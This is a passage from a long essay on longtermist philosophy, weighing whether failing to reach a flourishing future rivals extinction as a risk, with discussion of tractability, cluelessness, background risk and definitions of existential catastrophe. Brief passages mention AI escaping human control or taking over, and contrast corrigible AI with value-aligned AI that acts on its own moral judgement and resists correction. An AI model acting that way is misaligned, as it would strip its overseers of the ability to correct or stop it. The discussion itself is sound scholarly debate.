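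That calculation assumes a limit on how bad a future can be, matching the limit on how good it can be. Such a limit is hard to believe in, because it implies that once a world is bad enough, adding astronomical amounts of torture makes it hardly any worse. Twice as much torture seems about twice as bad, however much there was already. If each miserable star system subtracts 0.76, with no limit on the total, two of them are enough to make the whole future worse than extinction. The target is then very hard to hit, because a civilisation has to eliminate almost all serious suffering.

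The other possibility is to subtract the bads from the goods first and then apply the function. This does make the target easy to reach, since a large enough surplus of happiness outweighs a great deal of suffering. But suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out the happiness elsewhere, so that the future is worth 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise its value to 0.76. MacAskill finds it implausible that such a tiny change could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

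These objections are serious, but totalism has implausible implications too. Under totalism, a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that harder to accept than the tipping problem can reasonably keep the easygoing view. They should then regard the common-sense utopia as a small shortfall, though a prosperous future with widespread suffering might still be a large one.

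### Getting many things right at once

A single serious mistake can spoil an otherwise excellent future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe civilisations that treat digital minds as property, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or divide the resources of space badly. Their inhabitants might be content, and would then have no obvious reason to correct the mistake.

The essay models this by multiplying several factors, each between 0 and 1. With scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02. In a more general version, each factor is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value of the future is about 0.03, while the 99.9th percentile, which stands in for the best feasible future, is about 0.48. The expected future is therefore worth about 6.5% of the best, close to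 MacAskill's own estimate.

That agreement depends on using five factors. With three, the expected future would be worth about 15% of the best, and with ten, about 2%. It also depends on treating the factors as independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds properly would probably make better decisions about other things too. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected future would be worth about 17% of the best, which is considerably more than if they were independent but still far below the 80% or so at which survival becomes the larger problem.

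Multiplication also doesn't suit every good. A future with no art but a great deal of friendship might lose only what art would have added. Because no factor can be negative, the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant argued that people who redesign themselves and their descendants will become very different from us, so we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse replied that the essays set negative futures aside to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely.

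Moorhouse also described several optimistic positions that remain coherent. Someone might trust future people to discover what is valuable, or might care mostly about their own corner of the universe and expect to be able to protect it. They might also want things that other groups can easily provide. Moorhouse thought these positions were weaker than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

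Another participant accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but questioned the comparison to an island. They saw society as more like a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and thought the priority should be to improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better ones. If we are likely to miss the island even on the essays' own account, it may be wiser to aim for a very good and stable place that we can reach. This is a reasonable challenge to a strategy of pursuing the ideal, though MacAskill also warns against committing to any particular vision of it. It does not reduce the shortfall, because the participant also expects that we will probably never reach eutopia.

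Moorhouse conceded that measuring everything against the best feasible future has a "missing mood". A world with one hundred-thousandth of that value could be far better than today's, and all its joy and freedom would be real, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale puts such a world almost level with extinction. Anyone who can't believe that has a reason to doubt totalism, and with it much of the case that ordinary good futures fall so far short.

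## Whether the long-run course of civilisation can be steered

If good values won't come about by default, somebody has to bring them about, and it is hard to say how. Governments can prepare for a pandemic by stockpiling protective equipment, but they have no obvious first step towards making civilisation flourish in a million years. Someone could therefore accept that the shortfall is enormous and lasting and still work only on preventing extinction, where their effort is more likely to achieve something.

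Effective altruists usually compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives. Tractability is the progress made by a proportional increase in effort, such as 1% more resources. The increase has to be proportional when neglectedness is counted separately, because otherwise the easy early gains in a neglected field would count twice. Multiplying all three gives the good that an extra dollar does.

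### Why survival looks like the easier problem

In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Manheim (2025) argued in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that improving the future is much less tractable than preventing extinction. Researchers have a fairly short list of things that could plausibly kill everyone. There are clear ways to work on these risks, such as biosecurity and AI safety, and people can at least try not to cause the disasters themselves.

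Futures in which humanity survives are open-ended and branching, and few people have explored them. The effects of an action are harder to predict in more complex systems and over longer timescales. Manheim thinks the evolution of technology, society and morality is too complex for anyone to shape the outcome with even moderate confidence. Most interventions would probably help in some plausible futures and do harm in others, and we don't know how likely those futures are. For example, stronger international institutions might help a future world agree on how to treat digital minds, or they might give a future tyrant a ready-made world government.

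Doubt about whether an intervention will help or harm reduces its expected value but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Suppose an action will either raise F, the expected value of the future given survival, by one percentage point or lower it by one point. If the chance that it helps is q, the expected gain is 2q − 1 points. At q = 55%, the gain is a tenth of a point, 90% less than if the action were certain to help. Manheim's argument is much more damaging if nobody can say whether q is above or below 50%.

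The contrast with extinction is less sharp than Manheim suggests. He relies on a review of extinction risks that, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out, warns of "deep uncertainty", because anything that killed everyone would have to be historically very rare or entirely new. Manheim replied that the warning concerns human-made dangers, which the review treats as the important ones. But he considers these same dangers well understood. We can know that an engineered virus could kill everyone without knowing how much a given programme reduces the chance.

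### Spreading values

An obvious way to steer the future is to change what people care about. Brian Tomasik argues for this in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He has mixed feelings about preventing extinction, since settling space might multiply suffering, but he argues that spreading values would often be the better choice even for people without these doubts.

Suppose N people are competing to decide what the future looks like, and U of them want utilitronium, meaning matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Let P be the chance that humans settle space. For someone who thinks everything else is almost worthless by comparison, the expected value of the future is about

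P × U/N.

Raising either P or U by a given percentage raises their product by the same percentage, so the better project is whichever makes the larger percentage change. Tomasik guessed that a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to make a 0.1% difference to extinction, but might increase the number of utilitronium supporters by 1% to 10%. That larger gain depends on supporters being rare. If there were already 50 million, winning another 50,000 would also increase their number by only 0.1%.

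Tomasik then relaxes the assumption that other futures are worthless. If they are worth a fraction E of a utilitronium future, the value of survival work relative to values spreading is roughly

(X/Y) × (1 + E ÷ (U/N)).

With one supporter in 100,000 and E at one in 10,000, survival work becomes 11 times as valuable as before, which might not be enough to change the ranking. But if an ordinary future were worth 10% of the ideal one, as in MacAskill's main example, survival work would become about 10,000 times as valuable. Tomasik's case for promoting a rare value therefore depends on regarding nearly everything other people want as close to worthless.

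In *Against moral advocacy*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) thought it far-fetched that changes in social values would last long enough to affect how a distant society uses its resources. He guessed that persuading another 10% of the world to share his values would make the future less than 1% better in this way. A tenfold discount of this kind would reduce the low end of Tomasik's estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the same as Tomasik's figure for extinction work.

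Christiano's main objection was that moral advocacy wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it worked. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing future suffering, summarises his reasoning in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*. If one group campaigns for its values, others will campaign for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out. Everyone would do better to put the same resources into something they all want, such as survival. Tomasik resisted this argument at first but later found it more persuasive than he had expected. He now disagrees with his essay insofar as it encourages people to defect when they could cooperate, though he still thinks people should welcome being offered arguments and thought experiments.

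CLR replies that values are rarely exact opposites, and that nobody loses much if more people become altruistic. A reader objected that someone who starts to care about animals may spend less on helping humans. This seems right for money given away today, but if a future civilisation has whole galaxies to spare, a new concern for animals needn't take much from anyone else.

Advocacy can also provoke a backlash that returns values to where they started. CLR gives the example of the Westboro Baptist Church, whose campaign against gay people may have created more activists on the other side. But a few converts might still make a permanent difference if they help to decide how advanced AI works in the coming decades, even if public opinion later reverts.

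### Cluelessness

Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* explains why only some ignorance about the far future is harmful. Greaves calls the harmless kind "simple cluelessness". For example, helping a stranger across the road delays a few cars, which changes who meets whom and eventually who is born. Helping might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might refusing to help, and there is no more reason to expect one than the other, so the two possibilities cancel.

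Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Legal rights for AI systems might prevent people from exploiting vast numbers of digital minds, but granting them too early might make it easier for AI to escape human control. These effects aren't symmetric, so they may not cancel. If the evidence fits any value of q between 40% and 60%, the expected effect in the earlier example could be anything from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.2 points. Choosing 50% because it is in the middle would hide this uncertainty.

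Recent writers on unawareness add that some of the most important outcomes may be ones nobody has thought of. In 1700 no one could have weighed the danger of nuclear winter, since no one had the concept. These writers doubt that we can avoid this problem by promoting things that seem useful whatever happens, such as wisdom, cooperation and knowledge. Those things did good in fairly familiar conditions, which may be little evidence that they would do good in a world of rapid AI progress and space settlement. Knowledge also helps people with bad aims, and technological progress has already made factory farming worse.

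Work to prevent extinction has a more definite immediate aim, but it can backfire too. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses research into deflecting asteroids in *High risk, low reward*. A large enough asteroid could wipe out humanity, but Ord and others think the research would be a bad idea, because mining companies or armies might be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than to steer one away. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that work to prevent extinction also often prevents smaller catastrophes, from which humanity would recover but which could alter the direction of social and technological progress.

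The larger difficulty is that the value of survival depends on the future it leads to. In the comments on Manheim's post, the philosopher Tyler John argued that anyone who values preventing extinction very highly needs some model of what later generations will do. The model must include things other than survival, such as what those generations care about, and people might be able to change those too. Manheim replied that someone can want to prevent extinction without being a longtermist, or may care mainly about the next two or three centuries.

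That is a good defence of extinction work, but anyone who uses it can't also appeal to the astronomical value of later generations. If cluelessness makes it impossible to judge the far future, it undermines that part of the case for preventing extinction as much as the case for improving the future.

### The historical record

Nick Laing, another commenter, thought people had often improved the future by winning concrete changes in their own time. His examples included the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, nuclear treaties, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and free treatment for HIV. He was open to other ways of shaping the future, but wanted someone to explain how they would work.

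These reforms show that people can deliberately change laws and moral attitudes, but not that such changes last for millions of years. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of MacAskill's book on longtermism, applies the book's own test, which rates an influence on the future by its significance, persistence, and contingency (whether, and for how long, the same thing would not have happened otherwise). MacAskill's main example is abolition, which he thinks might never have happened without the early campaigners. Plant finds this hard to believe, because many people seem to arrive at the same ideas about rights at around the same time, and he puts the contingency of such movements "on the order of decades". Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, that is a very short time compared with a million years.

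It is also unclear how much difference the campaigners made. CLR raises the possibility that industrialisation made slavery obsolete, in which case technology may drive moral change and advocacy may only follow. Moral concern could also drive technology, as when concern for animals hastens the development of cultivated meat.

Plant is right that no historical case demonstrates steering over a million years. But his argument assumes that the same reform would still be possible later. Suppose a campaign brings a reform forward from 2150 to 2050, and lock-in happens in 2100. The campaign moves the reform by only a century, but without it the reform might never happen. The historical record therefore gives some support to the claim that civilisation's long-run course can be steered if lock-in is near, and very little otherwise.

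Plant anticipates the reply that AGI makes our own time unique. He thinks it sounds like special pleading, especially as MacAskill had argued elsewhere against the idea that we live at a pivotal moment. Scepticism about whether anyone has steered civilisation in the past also applies to efforts to prevent human extinction, since there is no confirmed case of anyone having done so.

### AI as a new lever

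Tyler John argued briefly that AI changes the situation. If powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals came to determine what happens in the part of the universe we can affect, people could predictably shape the far future by choosing those goals. Derek Shiller, another commenter, argued more generally that technology may make it easier to design institutions that perpetuate themselves.

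Manheim answered that building powerful agents with well-understood goals is AI alignment, which most people would consider much closer to preventing existential risk. He added that, without much more progress, powerful agents with simple goals would almost guarantee a terrible outcome, probably including human extinction. John suggested scaling up emulations of human minds, or building superintelligence from systems whose behaviour people could verify, but gave no evidence that either is feasible.

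Manheim's answer is right about much of the technical work, but it doesn't cover which goals to give the systems or who gets to choose them. An AI that reliably obeyed a dictator would pose no risk of an AI takeover, but it might still give the dictator permanent control of the world. Maxime Riché, replying to the same post, noticed that critics sometimes say extinction work and flourishing work are the same, and sometimes that they differ greatly in tractability. These claims can't both be true of the same project. Comparing their tractability is only informative for work that would improve the future without much affecting the chance of survival.

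Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) distinguishes two aims within AI safety, corrigibility and value alignment. A corrigible AI lets humans correct or stop it, which mainly helps them stay in control. A value-aligned AI aims to do good, so it could also give its users better moral advice, and might create something worthwhile even if it did take over. The two aims can conflict, because an AI that acts on its own moral judgement may be harder to correct. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill also describes AI character as a cultural force, since hundreds of millions of people already discuss personal questions with AI systems.

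### What people could do now

MacAskill accepts that the case for improving the future depends on whether there are good concrete things to do. The proposals in Forethought's essay include ways to keep options open and to make a better outcome more likely if civilisation settles on one course.

Governments could make an AI-assisted coup harder by requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help seize power, and by buying military AI from several suppliers. They could also delay the settlement of other star systems, or make it conditional on international agreement. New laws and institutions could expire unless a later generation renewed them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five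 years later.

The other proposals include deciding what rights AI systems should have, improving voting methods, and developing AI tools that help people check facts and make better decisions. Donors could pay for AI systems to do philosophical and strategic research as soon as they are good enough at it. Preventing catastrophes that fall short of extinction might also help, since a world recovering from one could be less democratic and less trusting.

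Many of these projects have a definite first step, which partly answers Manheim. Someone can draft a renewal clause, for example, without predicting the next thousand years. But a project that is easy to start may still do harm in the end. If one country or coalition led AI development by a wide margin, it could slow down at the dangerous moment without being overtaken, but it might also become the world's only power. Helping democracies to stay ahead could worsen an arms race. MacAskill himself expects that many of his ideas will turn out to be "misguided or even net-negative".

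Keeping options open is the most promising of these approaches under deep uncertainty, because no one has to know which future is best. However, later generations could also use a clause meant for revising a bad treaty to abandon a good one.

### How much harder flourishing work can be

Several practical obstacles make work on flourishing harder. Forethought notes that one company or country can build bunkers or fund alignment research alone, whereas rules on AI rights or space often need international agreement. People may oppose some improvements, such as rights for AI systems, because they would lose money as the systems' owners. Work on distant problems such as the ownership of galaxies may be irrelevant by the time anyone faces the decision. New fields take years to develop, so there may not be enough time if AGI arrives within three years.

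MacAskill and Trammell reply that neglect can make up for low tractability, and that tractability varies less than people often assume. Suppose each doubling of resources solves another 10% of a typical problem. If a problem is ten times less tractable, a doubling solves only 1% of it, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. If a problem is ten times more tractable than the typical one, one doubling solves all of it. Problems that allow any progress therefore often differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. This rule is useful for ordinary problems, but Manheim doubts that steering the far future is one of them.

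They find the history of AI safety more persuasive. In its early days, there was almost nowhere to work on AI takeover outside two small institutes, and they were very sceptical that anyone could make progress. Dozens of organisations now work on it. This growth shows that a speculative field can develop ways to use money and talent, but it doesn't show how much the field has reduced the risk. Fields that looked hopeless and stayed that way also get less attention than one that grew.

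In MacAskill's main example, where S is 80% and F is 10%, raising F to 12.5% does as much good as ending all survival risk, yet it closes only one thirty-sixth of the shortfall in flourishing. Survival work therefore does more good per hour only if flourishing work is more than 36 times harder, measured by the share of each problem that an hour of work solves.

The table keeps S at 80% and varies F. The last two columns give the break-even difficulty per hour of effort, measured first by the share of each problem solved and then by percentage points gained.

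| F now | F needed to match ending all survival risk | Times harder, by share solved | Times harder, by percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.25% | 76 | 16 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 36 | 8 |
| 30% | 37.5% | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

If F is 50%, flourishing work has to close a quarter of the shortfall to do as much good as removing all survival risk. Survival work is therefore the better choice if closing a given share of the shortfall is more than four times as hard as removing the same share of survival risk. Someone who is moderately optimistic about the future can thus favour survival work without believing that steering is close to impossible.

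These limits are per hour or dollar, so they already include any advantage from neglect. MacAskill and Trammell's least favourable guesses for flourishing work are that it is only 10 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable. On those guesses, flourishing work is still 3.6 times better if F is 10%, but survival work is 2.5 times better if F is 50%.

Manheim's case would need a much larger gap in tractability to hold at F = 10%. If flourishing is 10 times more neglected, it has to be over 360 times less tractable, and if it is 100 times more neglected, over 3,600 times. A gap that large isn't absurd for work that might be as likely to do harm as good, but he doesn't give an estimate. One participant in the forum's *Discussion Thread* suspected that improving the future was "not that much less tractable" than preventing extinction. No one has the data to settle which of them is closer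 to the truth.

### When other dangers remain

*High risk, low reward* raises a different doubt about the value of survival work. Longtermists often argue that extinction risk is high and that reducing it is therefore enormously valuable. Thorstad shows that high risk can make reducing it less valuable, because people who survive one disaster are likely to die in another.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has value v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

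v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, and at 0.1% it is worth almost a thousand. If one century is worth v, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f adds fv to the value of the future, whatever the level of risk. Even removing this century's risk entirely adds only v, because the risks of later centuries remain.

Reducing this century's risk is worth much more if the danger is short-lived. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend,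 but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would be better off trying to enjoy the time they have.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies this reasoning to an estimate of the value of biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce biological extinction risk by 1% of its current level, assuming that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. With a biological risk of 2% per century, the cost came to 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad adds the other dangers, for a total risk of 20% per century, and the cost rises to $50. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

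High background risk also shortens the time for which any improvement is likely to last, so this does not necessarily favour work on flourishing. In Thorstad's simple model, making every future century 10% better is worth 9.9v if the risk is a constant 1% per century, but only 0.4v if it is 20%. Removing this century's risk is worth v in both cases, and removing a given fraction of it is worth that fraction of v.

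Thorstad's argument therefore supports helping people in the near future more than it supports trying to steer the distant future. Both kinds of longtermist work would regain much of their value if the danger soon passed, perhaps because advanced AI put civilisation under a single authority that could manage the risks. Thorstad mentions that possibility but leaves it aside.

### Dangers nobody can prevent

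These arguments all concern where effort should go, and none of them shows that a shortfall is small or unlikely. If nothing anyone did could raise F above 10%, donors would have good reason to spend their money elsewhere, but the future would still be worth only a tenth of what it might have been.

Actuaries count deaths from incurable diseases because a table that left them out would overstate how long people live. Likewise, if a burst of radiation from a nearby star could kill everyone and no one could stop it, it would belong in a tally of dangers at whatever probability the evidence supports. Anyone who excludes flourishing shortfalls from the tally on the grounds that nobody can prevent them would have to exclude the burst too.

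A tally meant to guide spending could list tractability in a separate column. Combining it with the probability would make a danger that nobody can prevent look like an unlikely one. Tractability does affect the probability indirectly, since people are more likely to reduce a risk when they know how. But this gives an intractable danger a higher probability than an otherwise similar one that people can prevent.

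## The baseline, threshold and values that define a shortfall

To estimate the probability of a flourishing shortfall, we first have to define one. Extinction is fairly easy to define because it means that nobody is left. A civilisation that survives can do better or worse by any amount, so to call its condition a catastrophe we need a baseline from which to measure the loss, a threshold for how much loss is enough, and a view about what makes a future good. Two people who agreed about everything that will happen could still report very different risks if they made these choices differently.

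### Losses and missed gains

Greaves measures the loss from what we can expect now. On the definition she prefers, an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "humanity" is short for Earth-originating intelligent and sentient life. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X)).

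EV is the expected value of the future on present evidence, EV(C) is what it would be if C happened, and EV(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The left side is the value that C would remove. The bracket on the right is the value that extinction would remove, and α is the fraction of that value that counts as a large loss.

Greaves calculates EV(C) by "counterfactual imaging", which interprets "if C happened" in terms of what C would cause, not what it would reveal. A falling barometer, for example, is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down wouldn't cause one. Similarly, discovering that a dictatorship is permanent would be terrible news, but the discovery itself wouldn't make anything worse.

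Extinction passes this test for anyone who expects the future to have positive value. If C is extinction, the two differences are equal, so C removes 100% of the expected value, however large or small that value is. For a shortfall, the result depends on the baseline. In MacAskill's main example, the present expectation is 8% of the best feasible value. The table shows how an event that permanently fixed the future's value at a given level would measure against two baselines.

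| Value at which the event fixes the future | Compared with the present expectation | Compared with the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over six times as good | 50% loss |
| 8% | no change | 92% loss |
| 3% | 62.5% loss | 97% loss |
| 0.5% | 94% loss | 99.5% loss |

A civilisation stuck forever at 8% would miss nearly all the value it could have had. But we already expect 8%, so an event that guaranteed it would not lower the expected value of the future. On Greaves's definition, the event would be a missed gain, not a catastrophe.

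She has a simple model of the difference. Let S be a development that would make the future much better, where even the future without S is much better than extinction. Suppose, for example, that the future is worth 100 with S, 10 without it, and 0 if humanity goes extinct.

| Chance of S now | Expected value now | Change if S fails | Change if S happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 | −8% | +817% |
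| 50% | 55 | −82% | +82% |
| 99% | 99.1 | −90% | +1% |

When the chance of S is middling, its failure is a large loss and its success is a large gain. If S is almost certain, only its failure would make much difference, and if it is very unlikely, only its success would. With α at 50%, the failure of S counts as a catastrophe only if its initial chance was above about 11%.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to rank shortfalls beside extinction, because their case starts from the claim that a surviving civilisation will probably realise only a small part of its potential. The more confident they are in that claim, the less value can be lost if it comes true, and the harder it is to call the result a catastrophe.

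"Eucatastrophe" is a better word for what people working on better futures hope to bring about. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, borrow the word from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They apply it to events that greatly raise the expected value of the future, probably including the origin of life and perhaps the appearance of intelligence. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". If flourishing is unlikely by default, achieving it would be a eucatastrophe, and work on better futures would be an attempt to increase existential hope.

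### Measuring from the best feasible future

The obvious reply is to measure the loss from the best future we could reach instead. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think Bostrom's definition already does this, since it compares us with our most optimistic potential. On that reading, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find this unnatural because people usually use "catastrophe" for events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, we could call the billions of years of bare rock one long catastrophe, but it is clearer to say that a eucatastrophe didn't happen.

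Whether we describe raising the chance of S as averting a catastrophe or pursuing a eucatastrophe matters little to someone deciding what to do. In the model above, an increase of one percentage point adds 0.9 to the expected value of the future in every row of the table. The reply is therefore right that a default shortfall can deserve as much effort as a catastrophe. But that doesn't mean the shortfall belongs on a list of catastrophes, because readers will assume that anything on such a list would make the future worse than we now expect.

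The best feasible future is also hard to define. MacAskill and Trammell use the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, but that choice is arbitrary. In the model that multiplies five independent factors, the expected future is worth about 11% of the best if "best" means the 99th percentile, 6.5% at the 99.9th, and 5% at the 99.99th. Moving from the 99th to the 99.99th percentile more than halves the expected future's relative value without changing the future itself, whereas extinction loses everything under any of these definitions.

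Greaves also considers defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. She rejects this definition on the grounds that many of the disasters we worry about are bad precisely because we don't expect humanity to follow that course. If a population could overthrow its dictator by acting in perfect unison, its potential in this sense might be almost intact, even though everyone knows the uprising will never happen.

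Present expectation is also a flawed baseline, because it moves as events unfold and can make two disasters of very different sizes look alike. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and later eliminates the last hope of escape, and count these as two existential catastrophes. If the takeover cut the expected value of the future from 100 to 1 and the later event cut it from 1 to 0, each would remove at least 99% of the remaining expected value, though the takeover would remove 99 times as much in absolute terms.

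A moving baseline can also miss slow losses. Suppose value drift happens in ten stages, each removing a fifth of the remaining value. No stage comes near a 50% threshold, yet by the end 89% of the value has gone. Another of Greaves's definitions could catch this, because it involves comparing objective chances at two dates rather than considering a single event. By objective chances she means chances in the ordinary sense, as when President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. But the result then depends on which dates are chosen, since the drift counts as a catastrophe if they are ten stages apart but not if they are one stage apart.

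Known disasters cause a related problem. If everyone has known since 2010 that a takeover was permanent, people in 2023 already expect a bleak future, and the takeover no longer lowers their expectations. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the evidence available just before it happened. This doesn't help with a default shortfall, because there may never have been a time when the evidence favoured anything better.

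### How much loss is enough

Even with an agreed baseline, we have to decide how large a loss counts as "drastic". Greaves says that α might reasonably be 90% or 50%, and accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is vague. In the first table, an event that fixed the future at 3% would be a catastrophe if α were 50%, but not if it were 90%.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have studied existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, are more critical. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that the usual definitions are too ambiguous for rigorous risk assessment. The definitions don't specify how severe a loss must be, how likely it must be to be permanent, or how likely the event must be to count as a risk. Two analysts with the same evidence could therefore produce different lists of risks, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

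Any threshold will also give odd results for futures near it. If the threshold is half the value of the best feasible future, then raising the future's value from 49% to 51% of the best counts as averting a catastrophe, but raising it from 51% to 95% does not.

The choice of threshold would not matter if the future were certain to be either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the future will be worth between 0 and 2, and an 80% chance that it will be worth between 95 and 100. The risk of catastrophe is then 20% whether we define catastrophe as a value below 10, 50 or 90. If the future were instead equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, the same three thresholds would give risks of 10%, 50% and 90%.

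Dichotomy is the claim that likely futures fall into two such clusters. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that Dichotomy holds. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the claim a strict form, which requires that the value Earth's civilisation adds to the universe is very strongly bimodal whatever we do, and that no action can move the outcome into the space between the clusters.

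Either convergence on good values or a low ceiling on how good a future can be could produce two clusters, but both ideas face the difficulties described earlier. MacAskill and Assadi examine another, which they call the extremity of the best.

### The extremity of the best

MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean a hypothetical arrangement of matter and energy that produces far more value than any other. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that filled the stars with valorium would have an enormously valuable future, and almost any other civilisation would achieve close to nothing by comparison. The precise version of this hypothesis requires the average worthwhile use of resources, excluding the very best uses, to produce less than a thousandth as much value as the best.

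Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that is a bad reason to expect a shortfall, because future people won't choose among them at random. General Motors makes cars even though nearly all possible arrangements aren't cars. The chance of a shortfall depends on how future people are likely to use resources.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived brightness of a light or loudness of a sound rises only with the logarithm of its physical intensity, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings behave the same way. Both patterns could hold at once. For example, holding newborn twins may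 be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but still many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and ten neutral years otherwise. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. But people may be poor judges of experiences no human has had. Evolution gave us the capacity for terrible pain because an animal can die in minutes, and nothing it could gain in that time would help its genes as much as death would harm them. A mind with a different history might feel joy as intense as our worst pain.

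They conclude that we should be agnostic, which seems right. It is even harder to say how much better the deepest possible appreciation of beauty would be than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset.

Even if valorium exists, the possibility that different groups will divide the universe also counts against Dichotomy. If a group that makes valorium controls 30% of the stars and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% as much as the best possible one. The group's share could be any size, and a little more influence when the stars are settled might raise it to 31%.

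This argument is most convincing if there are only a few groups. If millions of groups made independent choices, their successes and failures would largely average out, and most futures with widespread settlement would have a similar total value. Futures would then form two clusters after all, one at extinction and the other around the average settled universe. But the second cluster might be far less valuable than the best feasible future, in which case survival wouldn't remove the shortfall.

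Uncertainty about the distribution of values also makes the threshold matter. Suppose you give equal credence to the two-cluster picture above and to one in which every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Your risk of catastrophe is then 15%, 35% or 55%, depending on whether the threshold is 10, 50 or 90. The choice of threshold is harmless only if you are nearly certain of Dichotomy, and nobody has yet offered an argument strong enough to justify that.

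A defender could answer that the two pictures shouldn't count equally, because if the best futures are a thousand times better when Dichotomy is true, then most of what is at stake depends on that possibility. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning would give more weight to a theory on which the best uses of resources are 100,000 times better than others, and more still to one on which they are ten billion times better. Unless our confidence in these theories falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme ones dominate the calculation and the expected value has no finite limit.

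### The cost of a safer world

Without Dichotomy, someone who only tries to avoid catastrophes can make the future worse. In Strong World Government, the example in which a new authority eliminates the risk of extinction from bioweapons but makes civilisation permanently less valuable, MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with the formula

overall impact = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

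Without the action, P₀ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K₀ is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. P₁ and K₁ are the same quantities with the action. The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good a surviving civilisation will be.

Suppose the future is worth 100 without a catastrophe or a world government. A world government reduces the risk of extinction from 1% to 0, so P rises from 0.99 to 1 and the existential impact is 0.01 × 100, or +1. It also lowers the value of civilisation by 5%, so the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The total is −4, but only the +1 counts under Maxipok.

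The threshold causes the problem here. A 5% loss is much too small to count as drastic, so a risk tally would show the risk falling from 1% to zero. If we lowered the threshold enough to include a 5% loss, the tally would rise from 1% to 100%, because the loss is certain. The first tally leaves out the loss the government causes, and the second counts a slightly worse civilisation the same as extinction.

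The example shows that following Maxipok can be a mistake, but not that it often is. The government would be worth having if it reduced the value of civilisation by less than 1%, or if the risk from bioweapons were 10% instead of 1%. In the second case, the existential impact would be +10 and the total +5.

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt similarly objects to the idea that Maxipok could be "false". Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow, rather than by one awkward case.

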